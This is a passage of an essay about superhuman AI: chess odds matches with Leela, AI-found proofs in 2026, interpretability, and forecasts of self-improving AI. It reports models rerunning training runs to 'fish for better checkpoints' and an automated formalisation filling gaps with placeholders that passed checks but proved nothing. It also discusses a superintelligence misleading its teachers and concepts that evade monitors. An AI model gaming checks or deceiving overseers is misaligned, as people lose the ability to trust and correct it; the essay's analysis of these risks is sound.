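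More thinking time helps people a great deal. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz but only about 2320 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against it at knight odds in January 2025. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman as reporting that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match. In five slow games without both knights, Leela performed at only about 1740. The essay's estimate for a missing queen may therefore be roughly right when people have hours to think.

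If the program plays at about 3500 Elo with all its pieces, a 2600 player should score about half a point in a hundred games by the Elo formula. Removing one of the program's knights and giving the human plenty of time raises that to about 50 points. So a modest advantage in resources can cancel a very large difference in skill, but only for a player who is already an expert.

The odds versions avoid exchanges rather than simply playing the strongest moves, because a player with eight points of material against nine is better placed than one with four against five. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping the position tense matters more in these games than finding the best move, even if the program has to sacrifice more pawns. A tense position gives the human many chances to make mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook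 odds, and some players lost with more than 90%.

Results from casual online games probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and that people copy Leela's speed and play too fast. The Jerusalem event avoided the first problem by fixing the number of games, and it paid prizes so that people would take the games seriously. But its players may have been stronger than their ratings indicated, since most were young and presumably still improving.

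Removing a chess program's pieces also reduces its options. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, lost every game against Leela when it was missing only its queen. He then played it without its bishops and knights, and beat it after about 40 minutes. Once Leela had little left but a king and a rook, it had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger.

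### What a game leaves out

Ratings and match results measure a program's play only against the opponents it has met, and superhuman Go programs can lose to unusual strategies that weak players can follow. By 2025, researchers had trained programs to resist the known strategies, but new strategies still beat them. An observer who correctly expects a program to beat every professional can therefore still be wrong about its next game against someone who has searched for its weaknesses.

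AlphaGo's move 37 surprised nearly everyone, but anyone could have included it in a list of possible moves beforehand, because the rules allowed AlphaGo only to play on one of the 325 empty points or pass. Nobody can list every action open to an agent acting in the world.

Games also make it unusually easy to check whether a decision was good. Shin and colleagues could score human moves because KataGo evaluates positions more accurately than any person, and Schut and colleagues graded the puzzles against AlphaZero's answers. If a superintelligence proposed an economic policy, there might be no stronger system to evaluate it, and people could not reset the economy and try another.

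The grandmasters could also assume that the moves AlphaZero showed them were its real choices. It had learned only to win at chess, and misleading them would not have helped it win more games. A superintelligence with goals of its own might benefit from teaching people something false. Its students might get better at every puzzle it gave them without learning anything about its plans.

The odds matches show how much skill can make up for missing resources, but only in chess. Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, enough to estimate how much a missing rook weakens them. Nobody has comparable records for an AI that starts with one data centre and faces a government with an army. A government could also do things that Leela's opponents could not, such as bringing in more people halfway through or cutting off the machine's electricity. The AI could try to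 acquire more computers, whereas Leela can replace a lost piece only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board.

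## How far people understand the work of current frontier models

A mathematical proof is easier to judge than a chess puzzle from AlphaZero's games, because a person or a computer can check a proof without being able to find it. In 2026, AI models settled several famous open problems, so there is now some record of how long experts take to understand ideas they and their colleagues had missed.

### Checking, following and finding

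Checking a proof means confirming that every step follows from the ones before it. A patient student can do this without understanding what the steps are for.

Following a proof takes more. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that before people approve an AI system for use, they should be able to reason about the case for its safety, explain it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The same abilities apply to proofs, since a mathematician who follows a proof can explain why it needs a certain assumption and what would go wrong without it.

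Finding a proof is usually far harder than following one. In 2019 Hao Huang settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, a question about yes-or-no functions, with a very short argument that people had missed for nearly thirty years. Aaronson estimated in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that the argument was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to understand completely.

Computers can now check mathematical proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. In 1998, Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack balls. The referees spent years on it and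 would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Fukui (2026) in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. Hales and his collaborators finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

Past bugs in kernels have let through proofs that 0 = 1. But Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that people had so far retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one.

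### Proofs that experts soon followed

The table shows how long experts needed for some of the best-known results that AI models found in 2026. The times start at the public announcement, so they leave out any earlier period when experts saw the proof privately.

| Result | Announced | When experts could explain the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | 20 May | The same day |
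| The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses are false | 5 October | The same day |
| The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is true | 6 October | Within two weeks |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | Early November | Within days |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Only partly by 5 December |

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a square unit grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. He conjectured a limit on how fast the number could grow, and an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. The model used class field towers, which mathematicians had developed for different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how nine mathematicians published an explanation on the day the result was announced. They had presumably seen the model's argument earlier, since they first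 had to discuss, simplify and improve it.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did something similar when they simplified and strengthened the Anthropic model's proof against the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses. Strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than summarising it, because people can summarise a proof they don't understand but can seldom strengthen it.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about formulas that turn a long string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. A formula's degree is the largest number of different bits it multiplies together. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a formula of low degree can vary a lot only if some single bit has a noticeable effect on it. For example, the average of a thousand bits has degree 1 and no single bit affects it much, and for random bits it stays close to 1/2. The new proof shows that for degree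 *d*, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*<sup>6</sup>, however long the string is.

Researchers had already worked out what a proof would imply for quantum computers. On most inputs, an ordinary computer answering a yes-or-no question can imitate a quantum one by reading the most influential bit of the input, then the most influential of the rest, until the remaining bits hardly matter. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that a quantum computer therefore needs some structure in the problem to achieve an exponential saving in how much of the input it reads.

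*Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run with an unreleased Claude model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 8 November that he had not yet understood the proof, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. Aaronson had known of the proof for several weeks, and the experts may have had it for as long. If so, reading the proof took more calendar time than finding it, the reverse of what happened with the Sensitivity Conjecture.

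Aaronson didn't know how the proof worked, but he knew what the theorem implied, so he could still correct people who thought it had ended hopes for quantum computing.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model proved in October, is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both limit the error in an estimate of how many primes there are below a number *n*. The estimate treats every whole number *x* above 1 as having a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. It gives about 78,627 primes below a million, while the actual count is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √*n*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits the error to roughly *n*<sup>7/8</sup>. For primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, that allows an error of about 10<sup>21</sup> instead of 10<sup>12</sup>.

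Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that Claude's proof instead used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists who studied the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Claude also showed that more than 67.25% of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function lie where Riemann expected. These zeros determine how large the errors in estimates of the number of primes can get. Three weeks after that result was announced, Youness Lamzouri lectured on it in Bonn to a general mathematical audience.

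The people who followed these proofs quickly had unusually relevant experience. Dunn had helped invent some of the techniques used in the quasi-Riemann proof, and the four who explained the Aaronson–Ambainis proof had earlier proved a special case. Most other people, including Aaronson, relied on a few specialists' word that a proof made sense.

Some of the proofs were less readable. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson, her husband, on her first evening with it that it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Only a day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the released proofs.

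People may also be able to follow any one of these proofs but be unable to keep up with all of them. OpenAI released 377 results in October. If a team of experts needed two weeks to read each one, a single team would need more than 14 years to read them all. A hundred teams could finish in about two months, but only if every result had suitable specialists who were free to read it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

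On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper explaining the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But even Alpöge could not follow everything Claude produced. His note said that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

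Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence in it:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and not one that merely looks similar.
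4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, who had published the four criteria eight days before the release, said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The proof's length made it look more forbidding than it was. Alpöge said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than two years to read at ten pages an hour, eight hours a day. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of Lean, so most of the original was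 evidently unnecessary. Because the shortest proof is rarely the clearest, they also made an edition for readers that is about four times as long as the compact one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves one essential bound unproved. So within two weeks people could explain much of how the conclusion follows, but Rubinstein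 and Holtz both still had to take the hardest estimate from the machine's proof.

Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. AI may speed this up, as it did with the guide and the shorter proof. But people would then depend on AI for the explanation as well as the proof, and no kernel can test whether an explanation identifies what matters.

So far, mathematicians have learnt mainly that the proof needed less novelty than they expected. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that in October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that AI could not yet make headway on the problem. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March Tao had said that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. As far as anyone can yet tell,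 the proof did not need a new type of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which helps to explain why so few people can follow it. Even if experts can understand each idea separately, following the whole proof may take more expertise than any one person has.

None of these models is a superintelligence, but their work shows that people can understand ideas they had failed to find in decades of trying. This refutes the simplest argument for unknowability, which assumes that people can't understand anything they couldn't have thought of. It is much weaker evidence about a strongly superhuman mind, because the models learned mathematics from human writing and the proofs in Lean build on definitions that people wrote. A system that had developed its own mathematics from nothing might be far harder to understand.

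### When computers check human proofs

People have also used AI to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. In September 2026 Claude completed a formal version, largely on its own, in eleven days and more than 13 million lines. Fukui describes both episodes. Mathematicians had followed Wiles's argument for some thirty years before a computer checked all of it, but a computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they had followed it.

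The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, which play roughly the role that primes play for whole numbers. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had finished the proof, but one case stayed open until 2004, when two of them settled it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. About a hundred people wrote the hundreds of articles in the original proof, and no referee read them all. In 2012 researchers finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one of the main results the classification depends on.

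Mathematicians announced that a proof was finished, but it lacked a case for about twenty years, and perhaps nobody has ever read all of it. Much of what mathematicians call understood is an argument that several specialists each understand in part, so it is too simple to say that people understand human proofs and don't understand machine proofs.

Formal checking can also show people what they have failed to understand. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer who doubted the proof advised him to write it in Lean. To do so, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and he saw that he had never proved it.

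A proof checker that accepts some code may have checked less than the code's owner thinks. Park describes an automated attempt to formalise the refutation of Erdős's conjecture. Lean's library lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the technical checks but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest theorems in the argument. Someone has to read the final statement and its assumptions, even if nobody reads the millions of lines in between.

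### Relying on answers nobody understands

Park worries that institutions will come to depend on AI systems whose reasoning they can't examine. A model might advise on military logistics, financial risk or critical infrastructure, and be right so often that nobody can do without it. Every complicated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and someone then has to understand it well enough to find the fault. Much of Park's essay is about American budget cuts that reduce the number of people trained to do this.

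People already rely on many things they don't understand, such as medicines and aircraft, but they can usually find a specialist who does. Now there may be no such specialist. This matters less in pure mathematics than it might seem, because the kernel can confirm that a proof is correct even if no specialist understands it. Mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and they could use all of them as soon as the proof of the hypothesis passed the kernel's checks.

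The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is not enough, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and it must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge's 17 million lines were not yet a proof when he released them. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", since the primes behave as the theorem predicts whatever people call the argument. But people may be able to solve other problems with a method they understand, and they can't get such a method from a certificate. Tao has proposed that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof to replace the first one.

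Military or financial advice has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. Park suggests requiring AI systems to state the claims an important decision depends on in a form that a computer can check. This works only for questions that can be stated exactly, as do interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. Park admits that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question.

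### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, rather than what it produces, such as a proof. Developers can read every number in the network and rerun it as often as they like, so they have much better access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain.

This access has not been enough for people to understand the models. Park writes that existing tools reveal parts of a model, such as individual circuits, but that "fragments are not a theory". Nobody yet has a systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which kinds of reasoning will emerge as models grow. Some researchers are trying to translate a model's internal activity directly into text.

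Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, describe one such method, the natural language autoencoder. It turns a pattern of activity into a description in ordinary words, then tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original, the more information the description has preserved. Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that people understood the description, because the system might rely on details of wording that mean nothing to a human reader.

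Researchers use another method, the Jacobian lens, to look for internal activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's answer. It covers only activity that can affect what the model writes, so it may miss a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

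Researchers have fully explained some very small networks. Park recalls one that learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use with clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It calculated the answers rather than memorising them, treating numbers as angles and addition as rotation round a circle. The researchers could recognise this method because they already knew the branch of mathematics it comes from, Fourier analysis. A network that used mathematics nobody had invented yet would have been much harder to explain.

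### Concepts without human counterparts

Pierucci and colleagues propose that large language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". People could locate and measure one in a model's workings without being able to say what it represents. Xeno-representations differ from output that is merely surprising, such as the proof about Erdős's points, which people could follow once they saw it.

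The proposal is about distinctions that people couldn't adequately express even after careful study, not ones their language merely lacks a word for. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, where English has one, but an English speaker can learn the difference from a few paint samples.

Pierucci and colleagues support it with a counting argument. In an idealised model whose internal numbers can take any value, there are more ways to divide the possible states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so most of the divisions have no description. A similar count works for a real model, which has finitely many states. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, and there are about 10<sup>308</sup> ways to choose a group of those settings. Only about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of up to 100 letters and spaces exist, so almost none of the groups has a description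 that short.

The argument shows that there is plenty of room for concepts people lack, but not that any model has one. Nearly all of those groups are as arbitrary as a list of lottery numbers, and training has no reason to produce them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether trained models use such distinctions. Their proposal suggests a test like this:

1. Find a pattern of internal activity that recurs reliably, without starting from a human label such as "deception" or "politeness".
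2. Record which inputs produce it.
3. Strengthen or suppress it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.
4. Try to put into words what the inputs have in common.

If the first three steps succeed and the fourth keeps failing, the pattern is a candidate. To make the fourth step a fair test, researchers could give people the best available description and ask them to predict which new inputs will produce the pattern. They could also let people study examples without a description, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

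A pattern that looks like an alien concept could still turn out to be a combination of familiar ones. Networks often store several features in overlapping patterns of activity, so a single pattern might respond to both French text and legal contracts. One good explanation would show that a pattern has a human counterpart, but repeated failures to find one would not prove that none exists. Repeated failures to explain consciousness likewise could not prove McGinn's claim that people can never understand it.

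If such patterns exist, they would make monitoring harder, because people design monitors to look for things they can name, such as deception or an attempt to gain power. Engineers could still label an unexplained pattern with a number, record when it is active, and stop the model if the pattern tends to come before something harmful. But they would have to see the harm first, ideally in a test, to learn that the pattern comes before it.

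## Forecasts of AI that improves itself

The models that proved these theorems also help build their successors. I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that such a process would keep accelerating. Forecasters still disagree about whether it will produce a superintelligence within a year or two, over several decades, or never. Most accept that AI can speed up AI research, but they disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next.

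### A growth equation with three outcomes

Let *I* stand for a system's capability. In a simple model of self-improvement, capability rises at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*<sup>*a*</sup>

where *k* sets the starting pace and *a* determines how much the pace changes as the system gets better. If *a* is 1, a system four times as capable improves four times as fast. If *a* is 0.5, it improves only twice as fast, and if *a* is 1.5, it improves eight times as fast. The table starts each case at a capability of 1, with *k* equal to 0.693 a year, so that capability doubles every year when *a* is 1.

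| Time | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7 | 1,140 |

When *a* is 1.5, capability at time *t* is 1 / (1 − *kt*/2)<sup>2</sup>. The part in brackets shrinks to zero when *t* reaches 2/*k*, or about 2.9 years, and capability becomes infinite. No machine can be infinitely capable, so the model has failed by then. It leaves out the limited supply of chips, the time experiments take and the need to remove heat. Limits like these would slow the growth first, but we can't tell from the equation whether that would happen at a capability of 10 or of a billion.

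The three cases are hard to tell apart from early measurements. After six months they differ by about 6%, and nobody can measure the capability of an AI system that precisely. Forecasters also don't know *k* in advance. If they know only that capability doubled in the first year, all three values of *a* fit once *k* is adjusted. Halfway through that year the adjusted curves are again only about 6% apart, even though one of them becomes infinite after 3.4 years.

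Real data are harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic looked for a change of pace in its models' scores. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it came with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depends mostly on one model, Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6.

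Growth in an industry's total revenue can also speed up when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic's by a factor of ten, so growth in the total would have sped up anyway as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

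### Whether each gain makes the next one harder

If forecasters can't yet determine the value of *a* from data, they have to argue about it from what they know of intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence.

He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, some of them after a delay, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the reactor safe because he understood uranium atoms and had calculated beforehand when the reaction would begin to sustain itself. He could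 not have worked this out from a graph of past neutron counts. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same calculation for an AI.

The case for low returns is that many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If so, an AI that put all its effort into improving itself would soon stall. Hanson has made the related point that designers tend to take the easy gains first, so later ones take more work.

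Yudkowsky also attributes a middle position to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they learn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as it would if *a* were close to 1. On this view, AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and no single system would matter much compared with the rest of the economy. The forecast is still startling, because Hanson predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

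The case for high returns starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take natural selection ten times as long as the step before it. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their nerve cells. An AI could use each discovery to improve itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

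The evolutionary evidence shows that natural selection could easily produce better brains, but engineers may already have made the improvements that are easy for them. Hanson's point is true of nearly every technology, but it doesn't settle the matter, because better researchers find hard problems easier. Growth speeds up if researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. All of this history comes from minds that couldn't redesign themselves, which limits what it can show about minds that can.

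### How much of the research AI does

Companies now publish some evidence about the early stages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's own research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely on its own.

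Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude analyzed how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was. If the model overrated Claude's contribution, the 26% would be too high, though the same bias would probably have affected the February figure.

The share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't show how much faster research goes. If those tasks once took 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks could raise this a good deal, or checking its work could use up the time saved.

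*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

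OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but 15% once Epoch accounted for how much its method slowed training. The model appears to have copied older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method came closer to its gain but did not match it.

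The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most new ideas people try in machine learning don't work. One method is also a small sample. But another test, by the AI company Prime Intellect, had a similar result. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, although some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

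These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. A model that produces few original ideas can still write code and run experiments for researchers who do. The researchers then limit how fast the work goes. If choosing what to try takes a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher can work at most ten times as fast.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

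METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall effect. Staff from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4.

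If a straight line on the index represents exponential growth, a lasting increase in slope suggests that *a* is above 1, but only if AI caused the increase. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best scores nearly doubled around April 2024, about when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering.

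The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has really doubled the pace:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times once the uncertainty about AI's contribution is included.
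2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster than before, progress depends on the square root of labour. The researchers must then be getting through about four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

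Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Estimates of how much faster staff must work to double the rate of progress vary widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that working five times as fast would be enough, whereas Anthropic had estimated that it would take a speed-up of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it was then seeing.

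Cotra's square root lets us state the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson in numbers. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the research work an AI does, with the same computing power for experiments. Progress then gets √2, or about 1.4, times faster, unless the next ideas are harder to find. Growth keeps speeding up if each doubling makes them less than 1.4 times as hard to find, and slows down if the factor is larger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but METR observed one company for less than three months.

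### Predictions of when

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 of these predictions. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, and found no evidence for it.

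Poor forecasts were to be expected, because nobody can practise predicting an event that has never happened. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right.

Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 has held up better than Good's, with four years still to go. But 25 years is a wide window, and if one forecast out of dozens has not yet failed, that may be due more to luck than to method.

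### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters have recently tried to predict things they can check sooner. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
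| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
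| AI solves a problem like those with a Millennium Prize | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd, who had expected more progress than most people, still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

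Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants made a similar mistake with exponential series.

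The table makes forecasters look worse than they were, because its rows aren't independent. Anyone who wrongly expected the 2024 trend to fade would have forecast too low on nearly every row. The same people might do well in a period when the trend holds and forecast too high if it breaks.

### What became of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, presents its forecast as a story in which AI systems automate programming in early 2027, take over AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The whole story is less likely than any one part of it, because every part has to come true. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it to show how the parts could fit together, and included many dated claims so that others could check them. The story follows the course of events they thought most likely, but this does not mean they gave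 superintelligence an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think superintelligence will probably arrive later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, events that the story places 21 months after publication would take 32 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the story predicted 85%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, the leading company's revenue was far ahead of the forecast. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion a year, compared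 with the $38 billion predicted in the story.

Some of the grades depend on the standard used. The authors drew one of their graphs incorrectly, and progress on long programming tasks was 66% as fast as that graph showed but 104% as fast as their model implied.

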